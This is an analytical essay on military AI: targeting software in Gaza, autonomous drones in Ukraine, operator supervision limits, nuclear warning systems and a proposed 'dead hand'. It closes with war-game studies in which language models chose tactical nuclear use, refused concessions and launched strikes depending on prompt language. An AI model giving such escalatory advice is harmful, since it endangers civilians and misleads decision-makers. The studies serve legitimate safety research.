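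Israel's use of AI in Gaza has led to a similar dispute over whether the main problem was hurried reviewers or the rules they worked under. The Israeli military has used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and another called Lavender to search intelligence on suspected fighters. In 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers sometimes spent only seconds on a person Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

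Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and conclude that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point only in a footnote and give no review times, so it casts doubt on the original reports without refuting them.

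Thresholds can be dangerous even if reviewers don't rush. Suppose software scores people accurately, so that 90% of those who score 90 are fighters. If a commander accepts that score as enough to target someone, about 100 of every 1,000 people with that score will be targeted by mistake. At a score of 75, the number rises to about 250. Careful reviewers could catch some of these mistakes if they had other evidence about each person, but reviewers who took only a few seconds would catch very few. So both accounts could be partly true, with commanders accepting weak evidence and reviewers adding little to it.

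The two explanations call for different remedies. Longer reviews would help if officers were rushing, but not much if the rules required them to accept a 75% chance as good enough. It would be much easier to tell which explanation is right with records of how long each review took, how many names reviewers rejected and which threshold applied on each date, but the public does not have them.

### Whose decision is it?

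Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that it is a mistake to look for human judgement mainly at the moment of approval. Under what she calls distributed agency, people and machines that work together share the capacity to make choices and act, and this capacity arises from how they interact instead of belonging to either one separately. Designers decide what the software looks for, other people label its training data, and commanders decide how to use it. The software then shapes what an officer sees and considers.

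Bode places human-machine arrangements on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. Too much data, too little time and the wish to fight at machine speed all push towards the machine end, even if a person keeps the final say. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* similarly warns that as AI tools in general become normal, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed. Bode thinks machine agency may be a smaller problem when software sorts data than when it nominates targets, and she wants armed forces to map where each of their systems falls on the spectrum.

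Bode sees moral and legal dangers in this. International law assigns responsibility to people, but it is harder to say who is responsible when many people and programs contribute to one strike. The person in the loop may also take the blame for a decision they had little power over. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

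Minab fits part of this argument well. An analyst's note never reached the people who needed it, nobody connected two databases, officials cut the civilian-protection teams, and senior leaders ordered a very large first assault. None of these people had to intend to strike a school for it to happen. But nearly every contributing factor in the published accounts is a human choice or oversight, so the case is better evidence that decisions are spread among many people than that machines have much agency.

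The main reply is that commanders remain responsible however many people and programs contribute. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with earlier American strikes, including one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015. That strike came two years before Project Maven began, which shows that armed forces can make terrible mistakes without AI. Commanders choose which software to buy, how to configure it, how many people check its output and how fast to work. If they choose a pace too fast for anyone to check properly, they are responsible for that choice, even if they never see the mistaken target.

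This reply is convincing about responsibility, but it doesn't show that Bode is wrong about how decisions happen. Bode cites an article Crootof co-wrote when she criticises the idea that a human in the loop is enough. Both views could be right if we assign responsibility according to who had a real choice. The officer who approved the Minab strike may have had no way to see the analyst's note from 2019. But the people who cut the civilian-protection teams, sent out a target list those teams had not checked, or left the two databases unconnected could have chosen differently.

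## Who controls a robotic weapon after it is launched?

After launch, people can steer or stop a robotic weapon only while a radio or satellite link connects them to it. Without the link, the weapon follows whatever its designers and operators decided beforehand. Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine seem to use this independence to finish attacks on targets that people chose. In 2026 there were also reports of drones that chose their own targets, but the evidence for these is weaker.

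### Control before launch, in flight and by design

Suppose a crew sends a drone to look for enemy armoured vehicles. Before launch, the crew can limit its targets to armoured vehicles in one valley for the next 15 minutes. During the flight, an operator who sees its video can approve or veto an attack, or call the drone back. The designers may also have built it to refuse targets outside the valley and to destroy itself when its time is up. If the enemy jams the link between the drone and its operator with a stronger signal, the controls that depend on that link stop working.

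| Control | When people exercise it | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Before launch | Still applies |
| Area | Before launch | Applies only while the drone knows where it is |
| Duration | Before launch | Still applies |
| Approval or veto | In flight | Lost |
| Recall | In flight | Lost |
| Self-destruction | By design | Works on a timer, but not on command |
| Refusal outside set limits | By design | Works as well as the drone's own sensors do |

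The area limit can fail because Russian jamming disrupts satellite navigation as well as operators' links, and a drone that has lost its position can't detect that it has left the valley. In UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that some drones navigate by matching camera images to stored satellite maps. A timer or a small battery is a more dependable limit because neither needs an outside signal.

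A drone also makes fewer mistakes if there is less around it to mistake for a target. Suppose its software mistakes one in 200 harmless objects for a tank. In a valley with 20 such objects, the chance that it mistakes at least one of them for a tank is about 10%. In a town with 400, the chance is about 87% with the same software and instructions.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that weapons that select their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He thinks they can't replace human judgement in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. His opening example only partly supports this view. In 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to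 confirm an enemy position. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos says software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. His experience is a good reason for an independent check, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision.

### What a drone does when it loses its link

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when its communication link fails. An enemy can defeat the drone by jamming the link if it is designed to turn back or destroy itself, but if it is designed to carry on, the operator can no longer veto its actions once the link is jammed.

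Many Ukrainian drones continue to their target if they lose the link to their operator, using a function that soldiers call target lock. A person finds and marks the target, and the drone's camera and guidance software then adjust its course to follow it. Zhluktenko says operators often lose the signal before impact, and not only because of jamming. For example, a steep dive can break the satellite connection of the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone.

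NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it. At 100 kilometres an hour, those 500 metres would take 18 seconds. The target will usually still be what the operator saw, but an ambulance could pull up beside it in that time.

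The military benefit seems to be large. According to a CSIS study summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, this kind of guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in high figures. But the improvement is plausible, because the drone no longer needs a stable link or a highly skilled pilot at the moment when both would otherwise matter most.

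Ukraine's defence ministry has also tested the guidance directly, in a September 2026 trial described in Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. That standard is lenient, since a drone with a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would have a 50% chance of passing. The published scenario also has no decoys or civilian cars, so it does not test whether a drone can recognise the right vehicle.

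### Finishing an attack or choosing a target

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that such software can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards a target by itself. A drone may have one of these abilities without the others. Soldiers call the third "last-mile autonomy", and both sides now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

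Letting a weapon choose its target is a larger step than letting it fly itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. By that definition, a drone that searches for any truck to attack is an autonomous weapon, but one that follows a truck its operator marked is not, even if it flies itself.

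Some cases fall between the two. If a truck marked as a target drives behind a barn and a similar truck comes out, the software has to determine whether it is the same one. If the software is wrong, it has in effect picked a new target, although its operator and designers meant it only to finish an attack.

Reports disagree about whether drones in Ukraine can choose their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) said in June that they were increasingly able to do so when jamming cut off human control. In April, The Decoder had reported a CSIS study that found no system there could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. In August, Zhluktenko said that all the systems then in use on the battlefield still had a human in the loop to a large extent. Semafor's brief item may describe drones that only continue towards a marked target after losing the link,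 which would explain the disagreement.

### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported an attack about two years earlier by ten Ukrainian drones with no human in the loop. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, had described the attack at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy.

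Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* gives more of his account. A crew near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, sent ten quadcopters to search one section of the front in "Terminator" mode, in which they would attack everything their recognition software found there. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. Their operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

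There is no recording of the attack, so Kokhanovskyy's side inferred the result from a later flight by piloted drones. The front line was under frequent fire, so other weapons could have caused some of the damage. The later flight also couldn't show whether any of the soldiers had been wounded or trying to surrender when a drone reached them. Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for the attack, and he builds drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

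The date of the test is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts it in about mid-2024, while Glavcom places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would fit 2023 better. Homeland Security Newswire reports the test alongside a Russian strike in July 2026 without mentioning how much earlier the test took place, which makes the change look more sudden than it was.

Kokhanovskyy said that the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use. He said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. An officer from a drone regiment that was not involved in the test said his unit always kept an operator in control.

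If the account is accurate, the crew controlled where and when the drones searched but had little control over what they attacked. Limiting the search area could protect civilians and friendly soldiers only if the crew knew that none were there and none arrived before the drones did.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

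The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons for concluding that the drones were autonomous. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of them transmitted radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Because the Russians had not encrypted the module, specialists could see images of terrain for navigation and code that specified what kinds of object to attack. They think the operators programmed the petrol station as the destination and the software picked the final target there, most likely propane tanks.

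The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody steered the drones, but weaker evidence about who chose the target, since a drone can follow stored images of terrain to a fixed point without choosing anything. The code is better evidence about who chose the target, but its contents are known only through Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose country is at war with Russia. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones of this kind, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

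It is also unclear how much the software chose. Russian operators had already picked the petrol station, so the drone may have selected only which part of it to hit. If so, the three people died because the drone failed to get around a nearby building, not because it chose the wrong target. An operator watching live video might have steered away from the wall, though human pilots also crash drones. People made the most dangerous decision before launch, when they chose to attack a petrol station beside apartments with armed drones they could not recall.

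In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, trucks secretly carried drones close to Russian air bases. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Here too, people had chosen the place and the kind of target in advance. But a parked bomber is easier to recognise than most targets on a battlefield, and an air base normally has far fewer civilians nearby than a city petrol station.

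Such drones may have become more common since July. Ukraine says that Russia has tested them in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, where no deaths have been reported. In October, UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reported a claim by Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, that Ukrainians were detecting dozens of autonomous drones a day around Zaporizhzhia. His description includes navigating by landmarks, so some of these drones may not choose targets. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) said in November that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use.

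These attacks are hard to verify because there may be no operator's log or footage from the drone's camera. In Zaporizhzhia, the best evidence was available only because some drones failed to explode and the Russians had left a module unencrypted, and future investigators may have neither advantage.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it wants each operator to run several machines. Engineers can estimate the limit with a number called *fan-out*:

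fan-out = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1.

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and each interaction with the operator takes 10 seconds, the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) is 60/10 + 1 = 7. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to deal with six others.

An operator can manage seven drones without delays only if they need attention in strict rotation. The table shows how long drones wait when their requests can coincide. It uses a standard queueing model in which each drone runs unattended for an average of 60 seconds and then needs an average of 10 seconds of attention, with both times varying at random.

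| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 8 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 96% | 35 seconds |

With seven drones, the operator still has some free time, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 440 metres during its average wait for the operator. To keep the average wait under five seconds, the operator could handle no more than three drones.

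Assuming that requests arrive at random is fairly generous to the operator, because a jammer or a burst of gunfire may affect the whole group. If all seven drones ask for help at the same moment, the last one waits a minute. The operator also has to remember what each drone was doing. If that adds five seconds to every interaction, the fan-out falls from seven to five, even with perfect rotation.

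Fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working, is higher when each machine can work alone for longer. Landmines are the extreme case. A French researcher told AFP that a mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. It needs no attention, so one person could "supervise" any number of mines without controlling any of them. A person may therefore be able to keep many more machines working than they can stop in time.

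Recent trials have used fairly small groups. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns one operator to a whole raid by five bomber drones. This is useful evidence of how many drones one person can run, but we can't tell from the ratio alone how long the second bomber would wait for the operator's attention if two got into trouble at once. The ten drones near Chasiv Yar are a poor guide to supervision because nobody supervised them after they switched to autonomy.

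According to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, a Ukrainian ground robot on a supply mission drove 93% of a 20-kilometre route by itself, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. If the robot's speed was constant and watching it took no effort, the fan-out, or the number of such robots one operator could handle, would be 93/7 + 1, or about 14. The real number would be lower because another robot first had to scan the route with lasers, and the commander describes the operator as a "dispatcher" who keeps monitoring the vehicle. He says the ultimate goal is for one dispatcher to handle several robots.

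### Uncrewed aircraft beside a crewed fighter

A fighter pilot with uncrewed wingmen has the same problem, but must also fly an aircraft. Suppose flying and fighting take two-thirds of the pilot's attention. If each wingman needs 10 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone, the pilot can manage two wingmen with the remaining third, compared with seven at full attention.

The United States is developing uncrewed aircraft under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Small Wars Journal describes the approach as "compliance by design", in which engineers build legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start. Software may take over more of the sensing and coordination, but a person keeps the final decision to use force.

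Either a pilot flying nearby or a controller on the ground could control a robotic wingman. The pilot may have a short, robust link to it, but may also be dodging a missile when it requests permission to fire. The controller has more time but depends on a longer link. If jamming cuts both links, the decision stays with a person if the wingman holds its fire or finishes an attack that someone has already authorised, but not if it chooses for itself.

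Researchers commonly measure pilots' workload with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate factors like mental demand, time pressure and effort after a task. Researchers can also give pilots a second task, such as answering radio calls, and see whether they do it worse as the number of wingmen rises. But a pilot who has stopped checking the wingmen's targets would report a light workload and answer the radio promptly. As with air-defence crews, only planted errors would show whether the pilot was checking.

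### What the five expectations imply for robotic weapons

| Expectation | Who picks the target | Who can stop the attack | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Operator and software together | The operator, while the link works | A decoy fools both |
| Human-led partnership | The operator | The operator, until the link fails | The scene changes after the operator marks the target |
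| A few people supervising many machines | Software, within a supervisor's limits | The supervisor, if free in time | Several machines need help at once |
| Machines directing people | Software | Soldiers who refuse, or a commander above the software | A crew launches at a target it had no chance to check |
| Loss of control | Software | Nobody in time | People learn of a wrong attack only after it happens |

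Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones fit the human-led partnership, and they may come closer to synthesis than the planning software that the US Air Force tested. Terminal guidance makes a pilot far more likely to hit, while the pilot still judges the target, which the software can't reliably do. Experiments on human-AI teams also found more promising results when people and AI divided the work. But hit rates can't establish synthesis, because they measure how often drones strike what the operator marked, and a strike on the wrong truck still counts as a hit.

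The limits set before launch matter more when one person supervises many weapons, because the supervisor will sometimes be busy when a drone requests approval to attack. A drone that holds its fire until it gets a reply would miss some targets, while one that attacks after ten seconds without a reply would do so without human approval whenever the supervisor was too busy to respond. Commanders who fear a faster enemy will be tempted to let drones attack after a time limit.

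Ukraine's use of ground robots is some evidence against the expectation that machines will direct people. Its ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and in April President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. In a comparable operation in 2024, people still controlled the robots by hand. In these cases, machines took over soldiers' physical work before they replaced commanders' judgement, the reverse of what Sparrow and Henschke predicted. But robots still can't do everything a soldier does, and software could yet direct the crews who load and launch drones.

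Loss of control can mean being unable to stop a weapon already launched or being unable to correct how such weapons are used. If the reports are right, nobody could stop the drones over Chasiv Yar or Zaporizhzhia once they were operating on their own. But people on both sides could still decide whether to launch the next group, and after a mistake they could change the target type, shrink the search area or stop using the weapon. They could make those corrections only if they learned what had gone wrong, which is difficult without video or a log. Areej, in Homeland Security Newswire, wants reliable ways to intervene in and deactivate weapons that adapt in combat. A deactivation command can't reach a drone without an antenna, so its safeguard would have to be a timer, a small search area or a decision not to launch.

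The same fact makes Wood's comparison with dog handlers more relevant. A handler who knows how a drone tends to fail can refuse to release it over a town, even though they can do little once it is out of contact.

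## What would each expectation mean for nuclear weapons?

A person is a useful safeguard against a mistaken nuclear launch only if they have evidence that doesn't come from the machine that raised the alarm. The US president can order a launch alone, but almost everything the president knows at that moment comes from sensors, computers and officers reading screens. A promise that a human will make the final decision therefore covers only one stage of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use.

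### Six stages from warning to delivery

| Stage | What machines do now | What AI might add | What a failure could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of launches, and radars track missiles | Detection of faint or unusual launches | Report an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one |
| Assessment | Computers estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land | Comparison of many sensors, with a confidence level | Make a false alarm look confirmed |
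| Advice | Software helps planners prepare options in peacetime | New or re-ranked options during a crisis | Leave out the option of waiting |
| Decision | Nothing, where leaders reserve it to themselves | A response that follows automatically from set conditions | Start a nuclear war without a human order |
| Transmission | Networks carry coded orders and check that they are genuine | New routes around damaged links | Block a real order or pass on a forged one |
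| Delivery | Guidance systems steer missiles to stored targets | Changes of route in flight | Destroy the wrong place |

Errors in the stages at the top of the table are dangerous because every later stage can work perfectly and still carry out the mistake. The last stage also cannot be undone, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

Machines have done much of this work for decades. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, reserve the term AI for systems that learn from large data sets rather than follow rules written by programmers. They point out that such systems have little to learn from in this field. Engineers can train a model on recorded missile tests and simulated attacks, but nobody has recorded a real nuclear first strike, so good results in simulation may not carry over to a real attack. An enemy might also tamper with the training data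 so that the system ignores a particular threat, and the secrecy that protects NC3 makes such tampering harder to find.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence headquarters, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes concluded there was no attack. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him. Scott Sagan describes the incident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published declassified records of it.

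On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's sensors had detected nothing, and the number of missiles on the screens kept changing in ways that didn't fit a real attack. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD tested its links by constantly sending messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

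In the best-known case, just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed no missiles. He later said he had been at most 50 percent sure that the alarm was false. The satellite had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flame of a launch.

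Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov's report alone prevented a war. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for more evidence than a satellite signal. Even so, at a very tense time, Petrov kept a false alarm from being reported to them as a real attack.

The American officers helped by checking the original sensors, while Petrov also drew on his knowledge of how a real attack would probably look. His reasoning would not have helped in 1979, because the test scenario simulated the kind of large attack he expected. People also caused part of the trouble by letting test data into a live system. We know these stories because they ended well, and three cases can't show how often officers would catch future errors.

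### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how an accurate system can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because false alarms would be about 100 times as common as detected attacks.

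Over 100 million such days, attacks would occur on 100, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other days. Of the roughly 10,099 alarms, 99 would be real, so the chance of an attack when the alarm sounds is about 1%.

A second system that is just as accurate and fails for unrelated reasons would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about one of the 10,000 false ones. When both systems raise the alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 99%.

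The gain depends almost entirely on the two systems failing for different reasons. If the same AI model reads both sensors and mistakes sunlight for a launch on one, it may make the same mistake on the other. The table shows how quickly the second alarm loses value as the second system repeats more of the first's false alarms.

| Share of the first system's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of attack when both raise the alarm |
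|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All of them | 1% |

A shared fault that causes one in every 100 false alarms would be very hard to find in testing, yet it would halve the value of having both systems agree. An armed force that replaces two different old programs with one better model could therefore make the overall warning less reliable, even if each sensor becomes more accurate.

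An alarm also implies a higher chance of attack in a crisis. If leaders believe the daily chance has risen to one in 1,000, a single alarm from the same system raises it to 91%. The whole difference comes from a human estimate of the enemy's intentions, which may be wrong.

Petrov's reasoning fits the same calculation, and it used evidence that the satellites could not supply. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing five missiles would then cut the chance of an attack from 1% to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

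### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described it publicly in 1993. Hoffman's book gives a fuller account, based partly on information from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems.

In that account, leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would then check whether it could still reach the military high command, and its sensors would look for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers also considered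 a version that would launch without any people involved, but reportedly rejected it.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could turn the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch before the missiles landed. The argument is sensible, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have deterred an American attack.

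Outsiders don't know how much the officers in Perimeter's bunker could find out before they decided, or whether their orders left them any choice. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but nobody outside Russia can check how it works now or whether engineers have automated more of it. The officers are formally in the loop, but they would have lost contact with everyone who could tell them what had happened. They might have the time and means to refuse without the information to know whether they should.

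### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider automating its nuclear response. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, they warned, could arrive with so little warning that a president might not be able to understand the attack, choose a response and send the order before dying. An enemy that believed this might be tempted to attack. Lowther and McGiffin therefore proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance.

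*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because an enemy can't hope that a human will hesitate. The lack of a human who might hesitate also makes a false alarm very dangerous.

Many people criticised Lowther and McGiffin's article in *War on the Rocks*, including Luke O'Brien, who replied in the same magazine. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI.

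The proposal's weakest step is inferring that the country may be unable to respond because the president may have no time to. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, and the law provides for successors if the president is killed. An enemy would have to expect retaliation hours or days later, which should deter it almost as well as retaliation within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin have a better point about communications, because submarines can't retaliate if no order reaches them. But stronger communication links and clear rules of succession would address that without letting software decide.

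By the earlier numbers, a machine that launched on a single alarm would start a war by mistake about once every 27 years. If it needed alarms from two systems, and the second repeated 1% of the first one's errors, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about one in a million each day, or nearly 2% over 50 years. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, had a stricter trigger, requiring nuclear explosions and a dead communications link rather than a warning of missiles in flight.

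### Using AI to gain time

AI could also give leaders longer to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 8 minutes to assess the warning, and the order needs 10 to reach the launchers and take effect. The leader then has 12 minutes to decide. Software that cut the assessment to 4 minutes would leave 16.

Those four minutes are most useful if new evidence arrives during them, since more time with the same satellite data would add little. Satellites detect a launch within about a minute, but ground radars can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon much later. Radar works on a different principle from the satellites' heat sensors, so waiting for it could provide an independent second alarm.

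General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make them. The experts surveyed by Favaro and colleagues expected AI in command to strengthen crisis stability, and hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons to weaken it. The weapons can offset the benefit of AI, because an enemy that can blind a satellite or shorten a missile's flight time can eliminate the minutes that better software saves.

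Leaders can gain far more time without any AI. If enough of a country's weapons are sure to survive an attack, it doesn't need to launch within the half-hour. Since 1998, India has asked the United Nations to call for taking nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert", according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. Taking a country's weapons off alert would give its leaders hours more to decide, though they would worry that a rival might cheat or put weapons back on alert first in a crisis.

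### Language models in simulated crises

Officers may soon ask a language model for advice during a crisis, whether or not the model is connected to a weapon. Researchers have tried to find out what advice those officers would get.

Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers.

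At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game when there was no deadline, but used them every time and won 75% of games when there was one. A test that included only games without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from other differences between the scenarios.

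Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's action with a more violent one and told only that player. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. Payne's main text attributes the other two to accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves, although several of his footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. His counts of nuclear use include moves escalated by accidents, so the 95% may somewhat overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons.

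The games also encouraged the models to use force. Each game had a winner, one leader was inclined to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A real leader can lose territory and stay in office, and would have to live in the world after a nuclear war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports much more cautious answers. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country making the decision and the description of the threat. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and chose to threaten nuclear use 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

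Part of the gap between the two figures arises because 2% is a share of answers and 95% is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both players. If each move had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. To reach 95%, the chance per move would have to be about 9%. The rest of the gap may reflect the pressure of a continuing contest, different models or different wording. An adviser that seems safe when asked single questions could still be dangerous over a long crisis.

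The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the questions with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model suggests a nuclear threat in one of every five answers to a question, staff who ask it five times have a 67% chance of getting that suggestion at least once. An officer who already favours a threat could therefore easily find support for it. Consistency doesn't solve the problem, because the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

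Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when the acting country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use. But a model that advises on an opponent's next move might make a North Korean attack seem more likely than it is. In the warning example, a higher estimate of the chance of attack was enough to raise the probability that an alarm was real from 1% to 91%.

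Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed options left out private messages, talks with allies and requests for more information. The last omission is important because asking for more information exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a prompt can affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five models launched in nearly every case, whatever the language. In a further test with English prompts, Claude launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

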